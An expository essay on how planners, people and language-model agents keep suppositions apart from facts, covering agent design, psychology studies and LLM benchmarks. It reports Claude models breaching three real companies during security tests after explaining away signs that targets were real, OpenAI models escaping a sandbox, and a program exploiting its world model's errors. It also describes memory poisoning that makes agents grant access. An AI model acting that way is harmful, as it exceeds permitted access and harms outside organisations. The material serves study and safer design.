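5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no precondition is open, no plan is left or it has used up its allowance of investigations.
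6. It sends the best remaining plan to a *verifier*, which reads only w. The verifier checks that the grounded facts include or imply every precondition, and that the steps fit together and reach the goal. If the plan fails, the agent does not commit to it.

With ε set to 0.1, for instance, the planner would check the bridge if the predictor gave it a 0.55 chance of being open. If the predictor gave 0.97 with little uncertainty, the planner would use the prediction to compare plans, but it still could not send a van over the bridge on the prediction alone. The algorithm as listed doesn't check a fact it has already predicted. If the surviving plan needs that fact and the grounded facts don't imply it, the verifier rejects the plan and the agent has to plan again.

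To prevent what he calls belief leakage, Qu adds a rule that the predictor may use facts from w but never guesses from ŵ. The planner's weather figures show why. Before anyone looks outside, the bridge has a 13.5 per cent chance of closing. If the planner wrongly guesses that the south road is flooded and feeds that guess back in as a fact, a storm becomes likely and the chance of a closure jumps to 70 per cent. The planner might then guess that the bridge is closed too, and treat each guess as evidence for the other. The rule prevents one mistake from producing several more, but it makes predictions less informative, because the planner predicts each unknown separately and ignores how they are related.

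The separation leads to a guarantee. Let Q be the set of facts that the agent grounded after it started, and let e(p) be the greatest chance that its recorded answer about p is wrong. Then for any plan the agent commits to,

P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − the sum of e(p) over all p in Q

The proof relies on the verifier reading only w, so a false prediction in ŵ can't make it approve a plan. If every fact in w is correct, the approved plan is feasible. The chance that at least one of the added facts is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances of error, whether or not the errors are independent. With three added facts that each have a 1 per cent chance of error, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 97 per cent. With a hundred such facts, the bound falls to zero and is no longer useful.

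The guarantee assumes that the initial observations are right and that the verifier never approves an infeasible plan on correct facts. It also applies only at the moment the agent commits to a plan. If the bridge closes at 12:25, a separate monitor has to detect the closure and restart planning. Investigating can also change the real state. When an agent opens a fridge to look for an apple, the fridge is then open, so the agent records everything the action revealed.

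The bound also doesn't cover plans the agent has discarded. Suppose the bridge is open, but the predictor assigns high confidence to its being closed. In step 4 the planner drops the north route, confirms that the south road is passable, and sends the van that way. This plan is feasible, and the van arrives at 13:20. If the goal includes the 13:00 deadline, the verifier rejects the south route as well, and the planner reports failure even though the van would have arrived at 12:55 by the north route. Qu describes such errors as affecting efficiency rather than feasibility. That is accurate in his sense of feasibility, but these errors can still make order 17 miss its deadline.

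Qu tested the agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave. Its success rate, averaged over six kinds of task, was 98.7 per cent, against 98.3 per cent for the best earlier system, WALL-E 2.0. The difference means very little, because there are only 134 test tasks and a single one changes the overall rate by about 0.75 percentage points. The agent also learned from its failures in earlier rounds, and its success rate rose from 88 per cent to about 98 per cent after three or four rounds. Separating the stores therefore can't explain all of its success.

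The more relevant experiment removed parts of the agent.

| Version | Failure figure | Rounds of replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 2 | 3 |
| Without the rule for when to investigate | 4 | 5 |
| Without the verifier | 9 | 6 |

The paper calls the middle column a failure rate but gives no unit. Both 2 per cent and two tasks out of 134 would fit the overall results. Either way, failures rise more than fourfold when the agent relies on its predictions to commit to plans. But the verifier also checks whether the steps fit together, so losing that check may explain part of the increase. Qu did not test a predictor that could use its own earlier guesses, which would have measured the leakage rule's effect directly.

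On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the agent scored 61.36 on familiar tasks and 58.62 on unfamiliar ones. The strongest competitor, which predicts missing facts without checking them, scored 60.12 and 54.75. The agent's lead was larger on unfamiliar tasks, which would make sense if checking matters most where predictions are worst, but two small differences are weak evidence for this.

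### Learning from imagined experience

Some programs also train on their own predictions. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Around 1990 Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, an architecture in which the program learns from both real and simulated experience. After each real action, the program updates its estimate of how good that action is, along with a model of how the world responds. It then picks situations it has met before, uses the model to predict what would happen, and updates the same estimates from those predictions. Real experience is often slow or expensive to get, so a program with a good model can learn much faster this way.

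The imagined updates change the same numbers as the real ones, and the two can't be told apart afterwards. Suppose the planner estimates that the north route takes 40 minutes, which is correct, and after each real or imagined trip it moves the estimate one-tenth of the way toward the new result. Its model wrongly predicts 80 minutes, so after ten imagined trips the estimate is 66. The planner now prefers the south route, which takes 65 minutes, and stops making the real trips north that would correct the mistake. If a dispatcher sent it north anyway, with no more imagined trips, it would need 31 real trips to bring the estimate within a minute of the true time.

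A program can also learn to exploit its model's errors. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to play a video game inside a learned model of that game. The program found strategies that worked well in the model because it was inaccurate, but failed in the actual game. Making the model's predictions more random helped, since the program could no longer rely on any particular error.

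Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns its behavior largely from imagined sequences. It learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer trains its model of the world on recorded real experience and starts its imagined sequences from situations in those recordings. Imagined events therefore affect what Dreamer does, but it doesn't train its model of the world on them. This resembles Qu's rule that guesses may not feed later guesses, although Dreamer has no verifier that stops an imagined success from influencing a real action.

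Qu's survey of related work warns that agents built on language models can fail silently when they treat a predicted precondition as true. A delivery planner, for example, should keep driven and simulated trips in separate tables and calculate travel times from the driven trips. If it averages the two together, it can't separate them later unless someone has kept the original entries.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

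All of these designs depend on a boundary that someone has to build and maintain. In 1979, NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, was testing software on the same system it used to detect real missiles. On 9 November, simulated data entered the live warning computers and produced false indications of a mass attack. NORAD called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US General Accounting Office, describes the failure as preventable.

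NORAD responded by building a separate $16 million test facility with equivalent computers. GAO expected this to prevent a recurrence because tests would no longer run on the live system. The facility was an expensive way to apply the fourth step of our branching procedure, but it didn't rely on anyone remembering to label the data.

Two more false alerts, in June 1980, show why the form of a message also matters. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check the lines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers concluded within minutes that the warnings were false, because satellites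 and radars showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and the bomber crews went back to their aircraft. Afterwards NORAD gave the line checks a separate format with no field for missiles. The planner can take the same precaution by giving simulated arrivals their own format, such as a record that begins with "run 42 returned". It would take several errors to turn that into a record of a real arrival. If a simulated arrival instead had the same fields as a real one plus a box marked "simulated", a single error in that box would be enough.

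In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed failures in the opposite direction, in which actions meant for a simulation reached the outside world. It had been testing its Claude models in security exercises where a model searches a fictional network for hidden information. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) adds that the earliest cases dated from April, and that two of the organizations did not know about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them in late July.

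Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's statement that in most cases the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real", taking live systems for simulated ones. One fictional company in the tests shared its name with a real one, and a model entered the real company's systems in four runs. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* reports that in two of those runs, the model's reasoning noted that the target looked genuine but concluded that it must still be part of the exercise. In a different incident, though, an internal research model stopped once it recognized that it had reached a real system.

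Anthropic's explanation covers only its own models. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security reports that those models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which is a different kind of failure from a connection that someone left open. The report gives no basis for assuming that the models mistook Hugging Face for part of a simulation.

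Everyone treated the assumption "this network is simulated" as a premise. The models received it in their instructions, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that it was false. If the models had treated it as an assumption, a target that looked real would have counted as evidence against it, and they could have stopped to ask. But the two runs in which models explained the evidence away show that a model's reasoning shouldn't be the only safeguard. The testers could have had a separate program try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it connected. The planner needs the same kind of test, because writing "simulation only" at the top of a branch doesn't disconnect the tool that sends messages to customers.

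## How people come to believe what they only imagined

A human dispatcher who spends the morning working out how a bridge closure would affect order 17 may end up thinking a closure is more likely than he did before. He may also seem to remember hearing about one. If a colleague reported a closure and then admitted making it up, the dispatcher may still expect trouble at the bridge. Psychologists have studied all three errors since the 1970s, and they have two different accounts of how people usually avoid confusing what they imagined with what they know.

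### Tags that limit where an idea can go

The !Kung San of southern Africa hunt with poisoned arrows. The poison comes from one local species of beetle, and only its larvae are toxic. Cosmides and Tooby (2000) use this example in *Consider the Source* to introduce what they call the *scope problem*. Humans rely heavily on information that holds only in some places or at some times, and using it elsewhere can do harm. Inference makes the harm worse because people can draw further false conclusions from the misapplied information.

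As a solution, Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind limits where some ideas apply. By default, an idea has no such limits, and the mind can combine it with anything else it knows. They call these ideas *architecturally true*. A *scope operator*, such as "in autumn", "Clifford claims that" or "suppose that", restricts an idea to the conditions it names. A hunter can store "at Nyae Nyae, there are beetles suitable for arrow poison" without concluding that such beetles live everywhere. Othello can suppose that Desdemona was unfaithful with Cassio and infer that Cassio has betrayed him, but that conclusion should hold only under the supposition.

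They say a supposition is discharged when it turns out to be true or when someone makes it true, which is not how logicians use the word. A hunter who wants to catch a monkey supposes that he has broken the branch it would escape by, and works out that it would then be trapped. Once he breaks the branch, he can treat the rest of his reasoning as a description of the real situation.

Tags of this kind take effort to maintain, so Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to drop the source of a fact once the fact seems well established. Most people, for example, can't remember who told them that apples are edible. As a result, someone who later learns that a source was unreliable can't find everything they concluded from it. The separation can also fail outright, as when people are unsure whether they did something or only meant to.

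Most of the case for scope tags is an argument about what a mind like ours would need, but Cosmides and Tooby also cite an experiment by Gerrig and Prentice (1991). Participants read a story containing claims such as "most forms of mental illness are contagious", then judged statements that conflicted with their general knowledge faster than statements that agreed with it. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people store the conflicting ideas separately. That is possible, but people may also reject a claim quickly because it is strange, so speed is indirect evidence about storage.

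### Working out where a memory came from

The second account comes from *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). Source monitoring means deciding where a memory came from, for example from seeing something, dreaming it or hearing it from a friend. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of someone wondering whether they took their medication or just thought about taking it.

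On this account, people usually infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, rather than reading it from a stored tag. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the effort of imagining them. People often make this judgment quickly, but sometimes they look for more evidence or ask whether the memory fits with what else they know.

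Under the two accounts, people should make mistakes in different circumstances. If the dispatcher relies on a tag to tell where a memory came from, he will mistake his imagined closure for a real one when the tag has faded or he fails to use it, and how vividly he imagined the scene shouldn't matter much. If he infers the origin, vividness matters a great deal, because picturing the barrier, the queue of vans and the rain creates a memory that resembles a real one. He can then get its origin wrong without having forgotten anything. He can also make the opposite mistake, thinking he only imagined a real notice that he skimmed and remembers faintly. Losing a tag would not produce this second mistake if memories of real events have no tag. Cosmides and Tooby also allow tags for sources such as vision, so a swapped tag could produce it, but they would then need to explain when tags get swapped.

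A 1989 experiment by Lindsay and Johnson favours the inference account, though not decisively. Participants saw a picture and then read a description that mentioned objects missing from it. When the researchers asked only whether they had seen each object, participants often said they had seen objects that were only in the description. Participants who had to say where they had come across each object did not make this mistake. So people may have usable information about where a memory came from but not consult it until someone asks.

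Researchers have to be careful about concluding that information about a memory's source has been lost. In *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021) point out that a standard test shows the items without any feature of their original source. They designed a test that makes stored source information easier to retrieve.

The accounts may partly describe different moments. Cosmides and Tooby focus mainly on keeping a supposition separate from fact while someone is reasoning from it, and Johnson and colleagues on what happens when the person looks back. A dispatcher could keep a supposition separate from fact at 10:30 and still remember it as fact at 15:00.

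### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

People can also give too much weight to something they know they only imagined. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning, and others Gerald Ford. Each group was more likely than the other to predict the victory it had imagined. The students could not have mistaken the imagined result for a memory of the real one, because the election had not happened yet.

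Carroll attributed the effect to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Earlier studies had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and psychologists had attributed the effect to the causal connections people made while explaining. Carroll argued that ease of imagining could be enough to produce it. Later work found the same effect for events in people's own lives and showed that repeated imagining can strengthen it.

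Imagining can change behavior too. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying them. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second.

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments of this type and proposed a more general mechanism. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and decide what to look for next, and they give other possibilities less consideration. If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Even people who understand the difference between supposing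 and believing would then risk becoming more confident in what they suppose.

The dispatcher's case shows how this could happen. Suppose there is heavy traffic near the bridge on 90 per cent of afternoons when it is closed and 60 per cent of afternoons when it is open. Today the traffic is heavy. While he is supposing a closure, the traffic seems to fit very well. But the bridge closes on only 13.5 per cent of afternoons, so the probability of a closure given the traffic is

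0.135 × 0.9 / (0.135 × 0.9 + 0.865 × 0.6)

or about 19 per cent. The traffic is weak evidence because it is also common when the bridge is open. A dispatcher who thinks only about the closed bridge has no reason to notice that.

Being influenced by one's own imagination isn't always a mistake. A student who thinks hard about how Carter might win may remember something relevant about the campaign. But the experimenter chose which candidate each student imagined, and the two groups' beliefs moved apart, so they can't both have moved closer to the truth.

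### Imagined childhoods

Imagination also affects beliefs about the past. Maryanne Garry, Charles Manning, Elizabeth Loftus and Steven Sherman showed this in 1996 and named the effect *imagination inflation*. They gave participants a list of events and asked how likely it was that each had happened to them before the age of ten. Two weeks later the participants imagined some of these events, such as tripping indoors and breaking a window with one hand, and rated the whole list again. This time, 24 per cent of those who had imagined breaking the window rated it more likely than before, compared with 12 per cent of those who hadn't.

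The analysis concentrated on events that people had first rated as unlikely. In 2001, Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued that this could produce an apparent effect through *regression to the mean*. People's ratings vary from day to day. Someone who usually answers 3 on an eight-point scale will sometimes answer 2 and sometimes 4. If researchers select the low answers, more of them will rise than fall next time, even if nobody has imagined anything. Pezdek and Eddy reported that their own data fitted this pattern.

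Garry and colleagues replied that regression should affect imagined and unimagined events equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. This seems right. In the window example, regression could account for the 12 per cent whose ratings rose without imagining, but not for the extra 12 percentage points among those who imagined it, provided the two groups started from similar ratings. The criticism does show that the whole 24 per cent can't be attributed to imagination.

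Across such studies, imagining an event slightly increases people's belief that it happened, though they usually still think it unlikely. Some psychologists think people mistake details they imagined for details they remember. Others think the event feels more familiar when people consider it again. There is evidence for both explanations.

Researchers get stronger effects when they add suggestion. In *memory implantation* studies, they tell adults that an invented event happened to them in childhood and encourage them to remember it. On average, 47 per cent of participants come to have some experience of remembering the event, but only about 15 per cent have experiences that would probably count as full memories. Even those memories shouldn't be attributed to imagination alone, because the researchers also told the participants that the event happened.

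### Beliefs that survive their evidence

People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, which is called *belief perseverance*. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments on this with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received feedback on how well they had done. The researchers had decided the feedback in advance and later told them so. Participants understood this, but those who had been told they succeeded still rated their ability higher and expected better results than those who had been told they failed. People who had watched the whole procedure, including the correction, showed the same perseverance.

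Unlike Carroll's students, these participants had good reason to believe the feedback when they got it. But like someone who drops a supposition, they stopped accepting the premise and still held a conclusion they had drawn from it.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, looked for the mechanism. They gave Stanford undergraduates descriptions of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful man was the risk-taker for some students and the cautious one for others. The students wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two-thirds of them then learned that the researchers had invented the crucial information, had given other students the opposite pattern and did not know the true relationship.

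All 70 participants then estimated what percentage of a successful firefighter's choices would be risky, and what percentage of a failed one's. Ten of them were a comparison group who never learned which of the two men had succeeded and wrote no explanation. The table gives the average difference between the two estimates, where a positive number means that participants expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

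| What the students saw | Students | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Successful risk-taker, no correction | 10 | 51.8 |
| Successful risk-taker, then the correction | 20 | 36.0 |
| Nothing about which man succeeded | 10 | 25.5 |
| Cautious success, then the correction | 20 | −1.3 |
| Cautious success, no correction | 10 | −14.2 |

Without the correction, the two sets of cases left students 66 points apart. With it, they were still 37.3 points apart, so about 57 per cent of the difference remained, compared with about 71 per cent on the study's other two measures. Anderson and colleagues describe the correction as having "only a minimal impact". That slightly overstates the result on the first measure, but a large part of the belief clearly persisted even though the students knew the two cases were fictitious.

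Anderson and colleagues think the students kept the belief because they had written explanations for it. A student who has written that firefighters must act boldly in an emergency still has that argument after the cases are discredited. Forgetting the source can't easily explain why the belief persisted, since the students had read the correction shortly before they answered and said afterwards that they had understood it. In a second experiment, only some students wrote an explanation, and the results again suggested that explaining a belief helps it persist.

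Even if the students' argument was sensible, it was poor evidence for their conclusion, because they would have argued for the opposite conclusion if they had read the opposite cases. They learned from the correction that other people had received those cases, and those people had found an argument for caution just as easily.

### What weakens these effects

Telling people that information was false is often not enough to undo its effects. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that in early studies, standard debriefings generally did not completely undo several kinds of experimental manipulation. Ross and colleagues had more success with *process debriefing*, in which they also explained belief perseverance and discussed how it might be affecting the participants. This was generally enough to eliminate participants' false views of their own ability. Since then, researchers have also tried explaining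 how the false feedback worked and giving longer, more personal debriefings.

Another remedy is to consider the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to accept the study that suits them, find fault with the other and end up more convinced. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite removed the bias almost entirely. Anderson had reported in 1982 that students who explained the opposite relationship between risk and firefighting held on less to their original theory.

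Koehler's account explains why considering the opposite would work better than a general appeal to be fair. Someone who tries to be fair may still assume the favoured hypothesis is true while examining the evidence. Considering the opposite makes them examine the same evidence under a different assumption. The dispatcher, for example, would ask how often he would see heavy traffic if the bridge were open. In experiments, judging each possibility separately, instead of concentrating on one, has also reduced overconfidence.

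Explaining the opposite outcome can make that outcome seem more likely too, so these exercises may offset one bias with another without adding any information about the bridge. People who have thought of several good explanations sometimes feel less need for more data, so a dispatcher who has carefully imagined the bridge both closed and open may be less likely to phone someone who can see it.

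## How language models lose track of a premise's status

When a planner built on a language model supposes that the bridge is closed, the premise is at first in the text the model is reading. The planner may later save it in a note for another session. If someone trains the model on its old sessions, the premise can also affect the model's weights. In each of these places, the planner can lose track of the fact that the premise was only an assumption.

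### Premises in the prompt

A model may stop reasoning from a premise partway through its answer, even though the word "suppose" is still in its context. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for this and other faults using WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended what-if questions collected from websites such as *xkcd What If* and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 history and society, and 28 both. One premise discussed in the paper is that people had never widely adopted smartphones.

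Such questions have no single right answer, so Wang and colleagues score the reasoning in two ways. For the *process metric*, a language model splits each answer into claims and draws an arrow wherever one claim seems to cause or lead to another. It then checks whether the text explicitly supports each arrow, and the score is the share that pass. The metric doesn't check whether a stated cause is a real one, so "The bridge closes, so the south road floods" would pass, just as "The bridge closes, so the van takes the south route" would. For the *rubric metric*, the judge marks the answer from 1 to 10 on requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two metrics.

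| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Weak answers with premise drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 38.6% |

The last column shows how often an answer departed from its premise, for instance by returning to assumptions that hold only in the actual world. This is a leak in reverse, because a fact from outside enters the hypothetical context. The planner would make this mistake if it supposed a closure and then gave the van 40 minutes for the trip. The percentages cover only answers that scored below 60, so they don't measure how often the models depart from a premise overall. Among these weak answers, gaps in the causal story were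 more common than departures from the premise, at 49 to 70 per cent depending on the model.

The same six models scored between 90 and 93 per cent on IfQA, an older test whose counterfactual questions have short reference answers. They may stay consistent with a premise more easily for one step than throughout a long explanation. But IfQA only compares the final answer with a reference, so it could miss faults that WhatIfBench would catch.

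The scores come from an automatic judge, GPT-5.4, made by the same company as the top-scoring model. When Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead, the ranking stayed the same and the final scores changed by 0.6 points on average. Two prompting methods designed for counterfactual questions raised GPT-5.5's score only slightly, by 2.6 and 1.4 points.

### Answering a different question

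A model may also answer a question about the world when asked what a person believes. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) discusses a study of this problem led by James Zou and Mirac Suzgun. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the researchers put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o. The newest models were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones but had trouble with sentences beginning "I believe that".

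One of the tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", but models answered "no" more often when X was false. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes the models as failing to correct the speaker's false belief, which is misleading here because the task only requires the model to acknowledge that the speaker holds the belief.

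In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with ten newer models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

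They traced the errors to fact-checking. When a model checked in its written reasoning whether the statement was true, it answered correctly on 25 per cent of false statements, compared with 76 per cent when it reasoned otherwise. They then added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false statements.

| Wording | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
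|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

Since one sentence changes the result so much, the models can evidently do most of the task but often misinterpret what it asks. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because any instruction that makes a model more likely to say yes would also raise its score. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. When they reduced the model's attention to the statement while it answered, its accuracy on false statements rose from 59 to 71 per cent. Its accuracy when asked whether those statements were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent, so it had not simply become more likely to say yes. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit. All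 ten have publicly available weights, and closed models may behave differently.

A planning model can make the same mistake when it summarizes a session. If a dispatcher wrote "I'm assuming the bridge is closed from noon", the summary should record that he assumed it. If the model checks the records first, it may write that the bridge is open, and the summary then won't explain to the next session's model why the dispatcher wanted a different route. Telling the model not to check facts makes sense when it is summarizing what people assumed, but not when it is deciding what to believe.

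### Premises in written memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions using memory software, in which a language model rewrites each conversation as short statements. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens to a claim's status during this rewriting and when an agent later reads the statements.

Kwon's test agent decides who may use a company's resources. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. For each request, the agent can grant access, deny it, or escalate, which means passing the decision on because it can't reliably determine the person's clearance. A fictional employee called Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory describes her as an admin. Kwon chose access control because it makes the agent's reliance on its memory easy to see, and he doesn't recommend running a real system this way.

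He first put the false claim directly into the prompt, without any memory software, and worded it in seven ways. The table shows the share of requests that each of five models wrongly granted. Each figure is based on 72 decisions.

| What the agent reads about Alice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
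| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, citing a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| She is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A hedged claim with "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81 per cent is the highest rate the mix of requests allowed, so the agent granted everything that an admin may have and a viewer may not. Naming a source made almost no difference, except with Haiku, and a forged official source worked as well as a plain statement. Expressing doubt in the sentence itself made a large difference. When Kwon made Alice an admin and the memory falsely called her a viewer, the three models he tested denied her access she should have had, so the agents were not simply inclined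 to say yes.

Some expressions of doubt did not stop the models from wrongly granting access. In a further test, four of the models wrongly granted access 81 per cent of the time when told "Alice is reportedly an admin", and the fifth did so 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt in their written reasons for these grants. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases but still granted access. Some of the five models date from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5 per cent of requests based on hearsay.

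### What the memory software changed

Kwon then gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, remarks such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". He used five phrasings, and both products turned all five into statements that Alice was an admin, without recording who had said so. For example, mem0 reduced a remark at the end of a chat about a broken coffee machine to "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". A third store kept each message word for word. With those records, Sonnet granted no requests it should have refused, but the other four models granted as many requests as they did with the rewritten records.

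The five remarks contain no hedge, though Kwon describes the products as turning hedged remarks into confident facts. The remarks range from formal to casual, and one is buried in chat, but each asserts that Alice is an admin. The products removed the speaker and the setting. His separate measure counts a hedge as lost whenever the record has no word of doubt, even if the original had none.

A smaller test of Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a network and updates them over time, provides better evidence. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact in 12 attempts, but it did turn a claim introduced by "rumor has it" into one in 11 of 12. It also kept the original message, so a careful reader could still find the doubt.

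A record can also be true when it is written and become false later. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice had been an admin and then lost the role. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their records and the agent wrongly granted no requests. If the change happened elsewhere, the products kept the old role, and the agent wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. The planner's 08:00 observation of the bridge could cause the same problem if a note left out the time.

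### Labels, warnings and a second source

The obvious remedy is to label the record, for example as "unverified". The table's first two columns show wrong grants when the record was false. The third shows how often the agent escalated needlessly when the record was correct but still labeled.

| Model | False record, no label | False record, labelled | Correct record, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
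| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label made no difference for two models, and the two it helped most also escalated many requests that they should have decided themselves. Its effect also depended on the record beside it, so a designer can't count on a label that worked in one test to work with another record. When the label was used with records that mem0 had written, Sonnet had the most wrong grants of the five models, at 52 per cent, and Llama had the fewest, at 28 per cent.

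Kwon also tried a stronger warning, instructing the agent not to trust the record and to escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on every model, but the agents also escalated every request when the record was correct, which made the memory useless. This is unsurprising, because the record was their only information about Alice, so every decision depended on it.

The agents did much better with a second source. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice's actual clearance and told them to check the memory against it. They decided all 30 test requests correctly and escalated none. But the directory was always right, and the instructions described it as authoritative, so the test doesn't show what agents do when two sources conflict and either could be wrong. An admission gate has to determine what counts as adequate separate evidence.

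Changing how the software writes its notes also helped. When Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge in the statement it stored, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 per cent. The model still stored users' confident statements as confident, and the agent acted on them, so this method does not stop someone from planting a confident lie.

One independent researcher built the scenarios by hand and tested small numbers of cases. The models ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same output each time, so the percentages describe these scenarios and are not estimates for agents in general. In a second task, where the agent approved spending from a budget, naming a source again made no difference, but hedges worked less well. Adding "probably," for example, had no effect on GPT-4o mini.

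### From hedges to assumptions

Kwon's claims about Alice are not suppositions, because saying that Alice is probably an admin gives a weak reason to think she is, while a supposition gives none. Leaving "probably" out of a note overstates the evidence, but leaving out "suppose" turns the note into a report of a closure for which there was never any evidence.

Kwon's results on reading should carry over anyway. In the test of seven wordings, the agents saw only a sentence in the prompt and acted on how confident it sounded. "Order 17 will be late" sounds just as confident whether it came from a driver or a what-if run.

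The results on writing notes are harder to apply, because Kwon never gave the memory products a supposition. His default instruction for extracting notes is to record "durable facts" as short standalone statements. A model following it might rightly ignore a what-if discussion, keep the full conditional, or keep the conclusion without the premise, since "order 17 will be late" is short and stands alone. A developer could test this by running the planner's closure session through the software and checking whether that sentence was stored.

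The planner also has a practical reason to prefer conditionals. A reader can overlook the label "hypothetical" beside "order 17 will be late", but the conditional never states that anything is late. Kwon similarly recommends putting doubt into the claim instead of attaching a tag. The distinction isn't sharp in his results, though, since "recorded but never verified" resembles a tag and worked on all five models.

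### Premises in the weights

A company might train its planner's model on old sessions to teach it the local roads. Some of those sessions will contain simulated closures. Nobody can separate out the effect of those closures afterwards, as with the imagined trips that distorted the planner's travel-time estimate.

Researchers use *synthetic document fine-tuning* to study how language models lose track of a premise's status. They choose a false claim, have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat it as true, and then train a model on them. The trained model often behaves as if it believed the claim.

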